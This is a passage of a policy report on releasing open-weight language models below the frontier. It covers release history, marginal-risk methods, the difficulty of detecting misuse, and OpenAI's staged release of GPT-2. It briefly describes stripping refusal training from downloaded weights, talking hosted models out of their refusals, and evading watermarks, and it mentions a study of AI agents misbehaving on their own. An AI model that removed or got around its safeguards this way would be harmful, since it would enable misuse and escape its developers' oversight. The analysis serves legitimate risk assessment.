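# Effects of openly releasing language models below the frontier of capability

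## Which models were released, and how far they stood behind the best

An open-weight language model is a text-generating AI system whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download. Developers have published such models since 2019, and nearly all of them were below the frontier, meaning that at release they were weaker than the best models then available from any company. Some people expected these releases to lead to cheap propaganda, fraud and malware, while others expected better research and a market that a few firms could not close to competitors. To judge who was right, it helps to know which models were released, when, and how far behind the best they were.

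### Weights, and what a person can do with them

A language model computes how likely each possible next fragment of a word is, given any stretch of text. It does this through a long chain of multiplications and additions with a fixed set of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, a program feeds in text, measures how badly the model predicted what came next, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over billions or trillions of fragments. Training produces a file of weights, and the number of weights is the usual measure of a model's size. The largest version of GPT-2, from the American company OpenAI, had 1.5 billion. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, and its files take up 1.56 terabytes on Hugging Face, the website where most developers post their models (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

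Many recent models have two sizes because they use a "mixture of experts" design, in which the model uses only some of its parameters to compute any one fragment of text. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters in total, but only 37 billion are active at a time. Roughly, the total determines how much memory the model needs, and the active number determines how much computation it takes to produce each word.

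Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own machines without the developer's knowledge, study its inner workings, and train it further on new data to change what it does, which is called fine-tuning. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily Online, 2026) describes the commercial appeal: a business gets a capable base model without paying to train one, and can keep sensitive data on its own servers. According to Wu (2026) in *综述｜中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链*, a survey for the Xinhua news agency, Harvey, an American company that sells AI to lawyers, fine-tuned Kimi K3 in about 1,750 simulated legal work settings. The resulting model fully completed nearly twice as many legal tasks as the original.

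The alternative is hosted access, where the model stays on the developer's servers and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the options into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. The important distinction here is between hosting a model and letting people download it. A developer that hosts a model can log what people ask, limit how fast they ask it and close accounts. It can also correct the model for everyone at once, or withdraw it. It can do none of this with copies people have downloaded. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, conceded that it would have no control over how people modified or used GLM-5.3 after publication, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

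People who hold a model's weights can also remove its safeguards, whatever the licence allows. They can undo its training to refuse dangerous requests and take away the filters around it. Solaiman points out that attackers can also exploit systems they can only send questions to, so hosting a model makes misuse harder but doesn't rule it out. A developer can withdraw a hosted model, but has almost no way to recall weights once they are released.

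Hardware is one limit on this freedom in practice. Wen Zhou (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重*, puts the successor to Kimi K3 at about 5.6 terabytes in a standard number format and 1.4 terabytes even after heavy compression, far too large for a single consumer machine. An individual can download such a model but will usually rent computing power to run it or pay one of the many companies hosting it.

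Released models also differ in their licences. Some developers use standard permissive licences such as MIT or Apache 2.0, which allow nearly anything, while others write their own. noze's *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by an Italian technology firm, found that the GLM-5.3 licence follows MIT almost word for word, but requires any company with group revenue above $10 billion a year to pass a security review by Z.ai before selling access to the model. Press reports sometimes get these terms wrong. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, called K3's licence a modified MIT, but the model's own page, as quoted in SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, names a custom "Kimi K3 License". Such clauses matter a good deal to large cloud providers but do very little to stop anonymous fraudsters.

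Releasing a model's weights does not make it "open source" in the strict sense, which also requires releasing things like the training data and code. A few developers, including the volunteer collective EleutherAI, did publish everything. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts a model as open-weight if anyone can get its weights from Hugging Face, regardless of licence or documentation, and tracks about 1,500 such models. That broad definition is convenient here because the weights are what matter for both misuse and research.

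### The releases in order

The table sorts releases of weaker models into three kinds. In an *earlier generation* release, a company publishes an old model after replacing it with a newer one. In a *small by design* release, it builds a new model smaller or weaker than it could have, and publishes that while keeping a better one for itself. In a *developer's best* release, it publishes the best model it has, which is weaker than a rival's.

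| Weights public | Model and developer | Parameters, billions | Licence | Manner of release | Strongest hosted models then | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb–Nov 2019 | GPT-2, OpenAI | 0.12 to 1.5 | modified MIT | four sizes, smallest first | none on general sale | small by design, until the last size |
| Mar 2021 | GPT-Neo, EleutherAI | 1.3 and 2.7 | MIT | open download | GPT-3 | developer's best |
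| Jun 2021 | GPT-J, EleutherAI | 6 | Apache 2.0 | open download | GPT-3 | developer's best |
| May 2022 | OPT, Meta | 0.125 to 175 | non-commercial research | smaller sizes open, largest on request | GPT-3, later versions | developer's best |
| Jul 2022 | BLOOM, BigScience | 176 | RAIL, with banned uses | open download | GPT-3, later versions | developer's best |
| 24 Feb 2023; leak 3 Mar | LLaMA, Meta | 7 to 65 | non-commercial research | on application, then leaked | GPT-3.5; GPT-4 from 14 Mar | developer's best |
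| 18 Jul 2023 | Llama 2, Meta | 7 to 70 | Meta's own, commercial use allowed | download after accepting terms | GPT-4 | developer's best |
| 27 Sep 2023 | Mistral 7B, Mistral AI | 7 | Apache 2.0 | open download | GPT-4 | developer's best |
| 17 Mar 2024 | Grok-1, xAI | 314 | Apache 2.0 | open download, no chat training | GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus | borderline earlier generation |
| 23 Jul 2024 | Llama 3.1, Meta | 8, 70 and 405 | Meta's own | download after accepting terms | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | developer's best |
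| 20 Jan 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 671 (37 active) | MIT | open download | OpenAI o1 | developer's best |
| 5 Aug 2025 | gpt-oss, OpenAI | 117 and 21 | Apache 2.0 | open download | OpenAI o3, Grok 4; GPT-5 two days later | small by design |
| Aug 2025 | Grok 2.5, xAI | not announced | xAI's own, limits on commercial use | open download | GPT-5 | earlier generation |
| 17 Jun 2026 | GLM-5.2, Z.ai | 753 (40 active) | MIT | hosted for a few days, then open | two hosted models ranked higher | developer's best |
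| 27 Jul 2026 | Kimi K3, Moonshot AI | 2,800 | Moonshot's own | hosted from 16 Jul, then open | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | developer's best |
| 25 Aug 2026 | GLM-5.3, Z.ai | 753 (40 active) | Z.ai's own, near MIT | announced 14 Aug, weights after safety tests | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | developer's best |

The GLM-5.3 date comes from noze and marks when the weights were uploaded; Z.ai had promised them for about the 28th. The column of hosted models leaves out systems that laboratories kept private, such as DeepMind's Gopher, which Solaiman lists as fully closed. Compared with those systems, the models released in 2022 were further behind than the table suggests.

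For the first few years, parameter counts give a fair idea of how far open models were behind the best. GPT-J was about a thirtieth the size of GPT-3. In Solaiman's chart of releases from 2018 to 2022, language models under six billion parameters are mostly towards the open end, while the more powerful ones, especially from large companies, are mostly closed. OPT and BLOOM were exceptions, matching GPT-3 in size. They still fell short of the models OpenAI was selling by then, because OpenAI had trained its later versions to follow instructions and neither open model had that training at release.

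After LLaMA, a model's size was no longer a useful measure of its capability. Meta reported that the version with 13 billion parameters beat the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, on most benchmarks, mainly because Meta had trained a smaller model on far more text. A model of roughly GPT-3's quality could now run on a single good graphics card. Meta gave out the weights case by case, to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. On 3 March 2023, a week after the announcement, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a link to a copy, and the files spread across file-sharing networks within days. Meta sent takedown requests and went on approving researchers, but people could now get the model without its approval.

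The failure to restrict access to LLaMA was foreseeable. In a paper some weeks earlier, Solaiman had warned that gating a downloadable model is technically unreliable because researchers share files within their own circles. She cited Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights leaked 12 days after its first hosted release. It seems right to treat LLaMA as an open release from March 2023 onwards, whatever Meta intended. Meta released Llama 2 that July and let nearly anyone download it and use it commercially.

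Over the next two years the leading open developers changed. According to Lambert and Brand, others built mainly on the first two Llama generations and Mistral's early models through most of 2023, and on Llama 3 and 3.1 in 2024. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) reports that many Chinese laboratories also started from Llama. By December 2024 the best Chinese open model had passed the best American one in Arena, a public ranking in which people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. DeepSeek released R1 the next month. The table has no row for Alibaba's Qwen models because they came out as a steady stream of versions rather than in a single release, but by Lambert and Brand's count they are the most downloaded open family.

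By the summer of 2026, open models had come close to the best models on broad measures. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into one index. GLM-5.2 ranked third on it among all available models, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* (2026), and Kimi K3 later ranked third as well, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). GLM-5.3 scored 60 points, compared with 63 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 61 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026).

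The gap of one to three points does not hold across tasks. Z.ai's own *GLM-5.3* page lists the model at 84.5% on a test of finding known software flaws, slightly ahead of both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, it lists GLM-5.3 at 54.4%, Fable 5 at 78.0% and Sol at 76.5%.

The measured gap also depends on who does the measuring. In October 2026, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* introduced the company's next model with a score of 65.7% on a coding benchmark, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. The weights were out by 5 November, when TechNode covered them in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Wen Zhou reports that the model came first among open models and 13th overall on a ranking drawn from more than 17,500 real work sessions. Both results can be true, but they differ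 so much that any single number for how far open models trail depends on the choice of test (a later section covers the measured delay).

People often use smaller models than the flagship, and many of these are well behind even the best open model. Models under ten billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. They warn that automated systems inflate the counts for small models, and that a large company may download a file once and serve millions of people from it, so small models' share of actual use is probably lower. Still, noze found the same pattern within one release. GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model with 321 billion parameters, had 441,000 downloads by 2 September, compared with 94,000 for the full model.

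### Which kind of weaker model

Most of the rows are marked "developer's best", which is easy to miss when people cite this history to support a different policy. The precedents for publishing a superseded model come almost entirely from one company, Elon Musk's xAI. The clearest is Grok 2.5, which Musk called xAI's best model of 2024 when he published it in August 2025. By then xAI was selling Grok 4. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reports that the licence forbids using it to train other large models. Musk promised to publish Grok 3 within about six months and repeated the pledge in February 2026.

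Grok-1 was still the basis of xAI's chatbot when the company published it on 17 March 2024. xAI announced Grok-1.5 eleven days later, on 28 March, so Grok-1 was not yet a previous-generation model when it was released, although TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) counts it as one. xAI published only "a raw base model", in the words of TechEBlog's *xAI Grok 2.5 Open-Source Model Hugging Face*, without the further training that made it a chatbot.

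OpenAI released the main examples of models that were small by design. In 2019 it published smaller versions of GPT-2 when it already had the full model, and in 2025 it released gpt-oss two days before GPT-5. Meta followed in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a group of models meant to run on a laptop, which Fortune described in *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). Meta said it would also open the larger Muse Spark 1.2. Mistral 7B was small too, but it does not belong in this group because it was the first model from a company a few months old, which had nothing stronger to hold back.

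The distinction affects what a developer can know about a model before deciding to release it. xAI had watched people use Grok 2 on its own servers for about a year before releasing it openly. A company that releases its best model has no such record unless it waits, and recent waits have been short, with eleven days of hosted use for Kimi K3 and about twelve for K3.1 Pro. OpenAI could also compare gpt-oss with stronger models of its own, whereas Moonshot and Z.ai had to use competitors' models for that comparison, without internal access to them.

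## How to tell whether a release changed anything

The effect of releasing a model is the outcome with the release minus the outcome without it. The outcome can be anything countable, such as the number of fraud campaigns in a year or the price of generated text:

*effect of the release = outcome with the release − outcome without the release*

Investigators can try to measure what happened after Meta released LLaMA in 2023, but nobody can observe what would have happened if it hadn't. Researchers call this the counterfactual. Doctors face the same problem with a single patient, who either takes a drug or doesn't. They get round it by giving the drug to a random half of a large group and comparing the two halves. That won't work for a model release, which reaches everyone with an internet connection on the same day.

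People therefore have to estimate the second term. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to do it. The analyst breaks a harmful scenario into parts and estimates each part for a world without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and experts' corrections. The analyst then estimates what the models add. This lets other people dispute each estimate, but the estimates are still guesses, and they become less reliable as the last years without language models get further away.

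The answer also depends on what the release is compared with. If EleutherAI had not released GPT-J, a would-be spammer might have used GPT-3, waited for another group's model, or written the spam by hand. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible baselines: human performance, the world at an earlier date, the developer's own previous model, and a competitor's model. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), it is often unclear whether the baseline includes today's AI systems and, if so, whether it includes the developer's own. The same paper recommends stating any increase in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

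### Six steps from a threat to an estimate

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known method for making these comparisons. It defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk to society from deliberate misuse, compared with hosted models or older technology. The method has six steps drawn from threat modelling, the computer security practice of writing down who might attack a system, and how, before deciding what to defend. The paper applies these steps to software that finds security flaws automatically and to fake sexual images of real people.

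The analyst first specifies the misuse, who would attempt it, and how. "Cybersecurity" is too broad, because finding software flaws and writing malware need separate analyses, and a lone hacker has different resources from a state. For fake images, the threat comes mostly from individuals and online groups who target public figures or people they know.

The second step is to identify the risk that exists without open models. Attackers have long had free toolkits for probing systems and "fuzzers", programs that feed unusual inputs to software until something breaks. People have made fake sexual images with Photoshop for years, and by 2020 users of a Telegram bot had made more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with older techniques. The third step is to list the defences already in place. Companies search their own software for flaws, pay outsiders who report them, and layer their protections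 so that an attacker needs more than one flaw to get in. There are fewer defences against fake sexual images. Platforms can take down known pictures, but the software to make them runs on ordinary computers.

The analyst asks what open models add only at the fourth step. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search for flaws with open models. They also doubted that the developer of a hosted model could reliably spot such use, because a criminal looking for flaws asks much the same questions as a legitimate tester. They found that open models clearly added to the risk from the images, because someone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and share it with people who had no technical skill. There were already documented victims.

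The fifth step is to ask how easily people could defend against whatever is new. Defenders can also use language models to find and fix software flaws, and Google had already used one to extend the reach of a fuzzing tool. Stopping the spread of image models that run on a phone is close to hopeless, although platforms can still remove derivative models built for abuse. The sixth and last step is to state the uncertainties and assumptions, so that a reader two years later can see which part of the argument to revisit. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable for fake images and low for finding flaws, but the low rating assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that growing capability would not give attackers the advantage. That assumption needs checking again now that GLM-5.3 has slightly outscored leading hosted models at finding known flaws.

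### What earlier studies had left out

Kapoor and colleagues then scored one published study for each of seven kinds of misuse on how fully it covered the six steps. The table shows the scores.

| Misuse | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Evidence of added risk | Ease of defence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted phishing emails | yes | partly | no | no | partly | no |
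| Cyberattacks (malware) | partly | no | partly | no | partly | no |
| Disinformation | yes | partly | no | no | partly | yes |
| Biological weapons | yes | no | partly | no | no | no |
| Voice-cloning scams | yes | partly | partly | partly | partly | yes |
| Fake intimate images | yes | partly | no | partly | partly | no |
| Child sexual abuse images | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Six of the seven studies were incomplete. In the column on added risk, the four that scored "no" all concern text or code, while the three with at least some evidence all concern sound or images. So in early 2024, the worry about open language models in particular rested on studies that had not shown that the models added risk.

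Studies of misuse often had specific gaps. Musser's 2023 study of disinformation showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but left out the cost of distributing it, such as keeping up fake accounts and getting past moderators. Kapoor and colleagues think distribution is probably the larger expense. Gopal and colleagues at MIT tested whether people could use an open model to get information on pandemic-causing pathogens, but did not compare the results with what people could find online. As Kapoor and colleagues recount, RAND and OpenAI later ran studies with that comparison, and neither found that people with a language model did significantly better than people with only the internet.

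This survey is narrower than people sometimes suggest. It covers one study per kind of misuse, and some of those studies weren't meant to compare open models with anything. Kapoor and colleagues say that an incomplete study isn't necessarily a flawed one. Without a comparison, though, the size of the effect is unknown and shouldn't be assumed to be zero. The paper's 25 authors include staff of Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which all have a stake in open models, but the paper gives its reasons for every score, so anyone can check them.

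Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools and hosted models. Their framework is a joint project of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, which publishes open models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) also say in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that it is unclear how much counterfactual risk open models will pose compared with hosted ones.

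### A worked example, with invented numbers

In a hypothetical case, investigators know of 100 propaganda campaigns that used a certain released model. Someone who simply blames the release for all of them would estimate its effect at 100 campaigns.

But suppose 80 of those campaigns would have gone ahead anyway, with a hosted model or with human writers. This is substitution, and it cuts the estimate to 20. Now suppose that observers detect only one campaign in ten. The 100 known campaigns then stand for about 1,000 real ones, and if four fifths of all of them would have gone ahead anyway, the release added 200:

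*100 known ÷ 0.1 detected × (1 − 0.8 substituted) = 200*

Accounting for substitution lowers the estimate and accounting for missed cases raises it, so you can't tell from a count of known cases alone whether it is too high or too low. In this example missed cases matter more, and the raw count of 100 is half the true effect. If observers caught every second campaign instead, the true effect would be 40, and the raw count would be two and a half times that.

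The calculation also assumes that the 900 hidden campaigns are like the 100 known ones. That is hard to believe, and the known cases can't show how the hidden ones differ. Perhaps the organisers of the hidden campaigns chose the released model because nobody was monitoring its use, and half would have given up without it. The release then added 450 hidden campaigns and 20 known ones, or 470 in all. Or perhaps most of the hidden campaigns were small amateur efforts, and 95% of their organisers would have used another chatbot without it. In that case the release added 45 hidden campaigns and 20 known ones, or 65 in all.

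The 80 campaigns that would have happened anyway might have been smaller without the release. Suppose each of the 100 known campaigns sent 1,000 messages with the released model, and the 80 would have sent only 600 each by other means. The release then added only a fifth of the known campaigns but 52,000 of their 100,000 messages. Some campaigns that would otherwise have used a hosted model might also have been stopped, because the developer might have closed their accounts.

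There is good reason to expect a lot of substitution when a model is below the frontier, because a stronger hosted model is usually for sale the same day. The main reason to expect less is that hosted models are monitored, and some people will accept a weaker model to avoid that, though nobody has a good measurement of how many.

### Why misuse of open models is harder to see

Developers of hosted models can watch for misuse on their own servers, and several publish threat reports on the operations they have found and shut down. By default, developers of open models cannot see how their models are used, whether people run them on their own computers, on rented cloud machines or through a model-hosting company. Hosting companies at least know which model each customer is using, so Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers might work with them on some monitoring.

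SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* gives a rough idea of how much model use happens outside the monitoring that hosted services apply by default. Working with the internet-scanning firm Censys, the researchers looked for publicly reachable machines running Ollama, a popular program for using downloaded models. They found 175,000 in 130 countries, and nearly half could call other software tools (The Hacker News, 2026). The scan measured exposure and provides little evidence of how many machines were misused. Many of the owners may be hobbyists who got a setting wrong, and the scan would miss careful criminals, who would keep their machines off the open internet.

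Tracing output back to a model is also difficult. Developers can put a watermark, a hidden statistical signal, into the text a model produces or into its weights. But Casper and colleagues report that current watermarks in generated content can become undetectable after people compress, fine-tune or merge the models. Investigators can also try to work out from the weights alone which model a derivative came from, but doing this across all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. It also requires the weights, and someone investigating a phishing email usually has only the email.

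Records are incomplete even when a developer has the logs. Criminologists call crimes missing from official records the "dark figure", and *Deviant Machines* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents that misbehave on their own, which is a different problem from people misusing them. Anthropic's first scan of its records missed one of four incidents, and OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the training runs behind two reported cases. If companies miss that much on their own systems, a detection rate of one in ten on computers they don't control does not seem especially pessimistic.

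Counts of published misuse cases are biased in favour of open models. They will tend to include more cases involving hosted models, because those are the models someone monitors for misuse. A reader could easily conclude from such a count that open weights are harmless.

Records of misuse can also overstate the harm from open models. A hosted developer may catch a campaign before it reaches anyone, whereas misuse of an open model often comes to light only after it has hurt somebody. The known cases of open-model misuse will then be more harmful on average than the full set. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards, but these aren't necessarily evidence of harm, since many users may just want a chatbot that will write violent fiction. Some misuse of hosted models also goes unrecorded because it looks like ordinary work, such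 as searching for software flaws. An analyst who treats the threat reports as complete will therefore set the hosted baseline too low and attribute too much of the difference to open models.

Tse and colleagues suggest using the abuse that developers see on comparable hosted systems as a guide to what people do with downloaded models. This seems reasonable for learning what kinds of misuse to expect, but it is a much weaker guide to the amount, since the people with the most to hide are the most likely to have left hosted systems.

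### Which comparisons help

The simplest method is to compare conditions before and after a release. Lakatos's 2023 study of fake intimate images, one of the seven in the survey, compared how often online comments pointed people to sites offering such images before and after open image models became widely available. Kapoor and colleagues accept it as partial evidence that open models drove the growth, but note that it didn't compare open models with hosted models or with Photoshop. When Thiel and colleagues studied child abuse images, less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums they examined was photorealistic and computer-generated, which gives later researchers an unusually good baseline for measuring any rise.

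The effect of releasing a language model is hard to isolate because so much else happens at about the same time. LLaMA leaked eleven days before OpenAI launched GPT-4, so a jump in machine-written spam in the spring of 2023 could be due to either. People can also take months to build anything with a new model, so its effects may have no clear start date. A before-and-after comparison is more convincing when someone has measured the outcome frequently and can compare it with a similar outcome that the release couldn't have affected.

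Comparing open models with hosted ones avoids the problem of dates. Researchers can give two groups of people the same task and different tools, or test the models directly. A fair test of an open model has to include fine-tuning, because a determined attacker would do that. Tse and colleagues describe research in which people tailored open models for biological and cyber misuse and then compared them with other open and hosted models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that, for judging a particular release, other available language models may be a more useful comparison than the web. A fair test of a hosted model has to include attempts to get around its safeguards, since people can talk hosted models out of their refusals, and some developers let customers fine-tune them, which can weaken the safeguards in much the same way. These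 experiments measure what a person *could* do with each model but not how many people will do it, so they help with substitution and hardly at all with missed cases.

Comparing text models with models for other media is less common, but useful because they are released in the same way. The evidence of harm is much stronger for image models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse material. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found that people disproportionately used certain open video models, including Wan2.1 and HunyuanVideo, for sexual content. So open weights can change what people do, and researchers can sometimes detect the change.

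The evidence of harm is weaker for text than for images, probably in part because people could already produce deceptive text without a model. Almost anyone can write a deceptive email, but few people could make a convincing fake photograph before these models existed, and hosted image services can refuse to make one. Harmful images are also easier to detect. An abusive image is recognisable as abusive, and platforms keep databases of known ones, while a lie written by a model is hard to tell from one written by a person. The weaker evidence for text is therefore some reason to think that language models have added less harm of this kind, but not as strong a reason as it first appears.

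### When the baseline moves

Critics object that measuring marginal risk can miss harm that builds up over successive releases. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. With the second kind, each release raises the baseline for the next, so every new model may look acceptable while the total risk becomes unacceptable. A later section covers release rules that use this kind of baseline.

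Even when nothing is growing, measuring each release separately can also miss their combined effect. Suppose two companies publish near-identical models, and 20 fraud campaigns a year depend on having one or the other. Each release has a marginal effect of zero because the campaigns could use the other model, but removing both models would prevent all 20 campaigns.

Kapoor and colleagues would probably reply that this is an argument about which baseline to choose, and that their method leaves the choice to the analyst. They explicitly allow hypothetical baselines, so an analyst can compare today's world with one in which neither company published anything. Their second step also requires the analyst to state how much risk already exists, which makes the total harder to overlook. They never offered the framework as a complete rule for deciding on releases, since it doesn't weigh benefits against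 risks or cover unforeseen dangers. They also warned that a low marginal risk today doesn't prove it will be low in the future.

This reply seems right on method, but the critics worry more about what developers do in practice. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers use inconsistent baselines, and warns that shifting baselines could let absolute risk rise undetected. It is also tempting to ask only the narrower question, because it is easier to answer. To judge what Llama 2 added in July 2023, an analyst has to imagine a world without it that still had LLaMA and GPT-4, which is close to the real one. Judging the combined effect of all open releases since 2019 means imagining seven years with none of them, and there is very little evidence to check that picture against.

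## GPT-2 in 2019: a staged release watched for misuse

Of the early releases, GPT-2 comes closest to a test of predictions about misuse. In February 2019 OpenAI named the misuses it feared. It then published the model in four sizes, smallest first, and in November it reported what it had observed. People have drawn two lessons: that the alarm was false, and that caution had few downsides.

### What OpenAI feared

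OpenAI trained GPT-2 on text from 8 million web pages whose links Reddit users had upvoted. Given an opening line, the full model could continue in coherent prose for a page or more. But it produced reasonable text only about half the time on popular subjects such as Brexit, could do badly on technical ones, and sometimes described impossible events such as fires burning under water.

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI warned that GPT-2 could be used to write misleading news articles, impersonate people, automate abusive or fake social media posts, and automate spam and phishing. It therefore published only a version about a thirteenth the size of the full model, and withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It expected that some researchers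 would be able to rebuild the model, but thought that withholding it would limit how many groups could do so at first and give everyone else time to discuss the consequences.

This prediction is loose because OpenAI didn't say how much misuse it expected or how soon. Preventing misuse was also only one of its reasons for withholding the model. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with people in AI research, quotes a senior OpenAI employee who called the withholding "a symbolic thing" as well as a precaution. The employee thought publication habits would matter a great deal in five years and wanted researchers to start changing them early, even if it looked like a joke in 2019. Competition also played a part. In January, Google researchers had listed writing long, realistic articles among the exciting uses of a related model, and OpenAI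 wanted to shape the discussion first.

### The argument over withholding

Many researchers disliked the decision. One joked on Twitter that an improvement of 0.8 on a standard test had made the model dangerous. Shevlane records complaints that journalists had tried the model before scientists could, and a widespread suspicion that OpenAI was advertising its own work.

The joke was accurate about that test. The test measures perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. On a set of Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 had cut the record from 18.3 to 17.5. But on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can use a long passage to predict the next word, it had cut the record from 99 to 8.6, while people score between 1 and 2. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, pointed to the second result when he defended OpenAI in The Gradient's *OpenAI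 Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. That result seems more relevant, since the fear was about long stretches of believable text.

Zelikman worried most about "astroturfing", or faking public support for a cause. Someone had flooded an American regulator with fake comments against net neutrality, which were detectable because they followed nearly identical templates. GPT-2 could have made each comment different. He accepted that governments and large companies could build their own version, and he expected a copy to appear online within a few months anyway. But he thought researchers should learn how to handle dangerous models on a case with limited stakes before they faced a harder one.

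In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, published the day after the announcement, Howard (2019), a co-founder of the machine-learning group fast.ai, estimated the cost of rebuilding the model. He started from OpenAI's previous model, which took eight graphics processors a month to train. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed it would need 80 processors for a month. Renting them would cost about $50,000, and trial and error might double that. Someone willing to wait ten months could do it on about $20,000 of hardware.

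Howard concluded that withholding the model would give people at least a couple of months to prepare, which he welcomed. But it would also keep the model from small organisations and do little to stop the abuser he thought most likely, a foreign government with $100,000 to spend on an election. He thought the only practical defence was for many people to use the same tools to spot and answer disinformation. He was sure that someone would misuse the model, and said he didn't know whether OpenAI should release it.

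The two men agreed on most of the facts, including that the worst actors could pay for their own copy. They disagreed about whether setting a precedent justified withholding the model from potential defenders in the meantime.

### Nine months of watching

In May, OpenAI named its approach "staged release," which meant publishing the family of models gradually and using what happened after each stage to decide on the next.

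| Date in 2019 | Parameters, millions | What OpenAI published with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 | a paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 | sample outputs from all four sizes, some of the training text, a baseline for detection |
| 20 August | 774 | a technical report and a legal agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1,558 | a trained detector and notes on the model's limits and biases |

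OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and some accounts still use those figures.

For the May decision, OpenAI considered signs of actual use, experts' guesses about unobserved uses, and how much human effort the model still needed. It also considered demand from legitimate users and how soon other groups would publish something similar. It had no logs of what people did with the downloaded weights, so it relied on evidence from elsewhere.

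OpenAI also gave outside researchers early access to the larger versions. Its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* names four partners. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the model's text, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists could use the model. The University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well statistical methods could detect the model's text after fine-tuning. OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version, could still change its plan to publish the full model.

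Four groups is not many, and according to Shevlane, a member of OpenAI's policy team warned a colleague in April that they were "nowhere near" having enough research to make good decisions. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral board should choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors could publish unflattering findings without fear of losing their access.

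### What OpenAI reported

In August, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked out some of the better samples, as a propagandist would. For the November release, Cornell researchers scored the credibility of each model size out of ten. The 355-million version got 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The first doubling in size added 0.65 points and the second only 0.19, and OpenAI took the smaller second gain as a reason to publish. That reasoning is fair if the concern is how much readers trust a finished article. But the scores don't measure how many bad drafts a propagandist has to throw away to get a good one, and a better model might save the most work by reducing that number.

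The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist material, after which it could produce propaganda for each ideology. This showed that extremists could do the same, but not that any had done so.

OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company said was too low for the detector to be used alone. In August it had said a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy. Suppose one post in a hundred is machine-written, and a detector is right about both kinds 95% of the time. Out of a million posts, it would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written ones and wrongly flag 49,500 human ones, so about five flags in six would be mistakes. At 99.9% accuracy, about one flag in eleven would be a mistake.

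OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no code, instructions or actual cases, though it said it could not be aware of every threat. Shevlane describes the company's accompanying report as cautiously optimistic, since the feared machine-written disinformation had not yet appeared on public platforms.

### The people who rebuilt it

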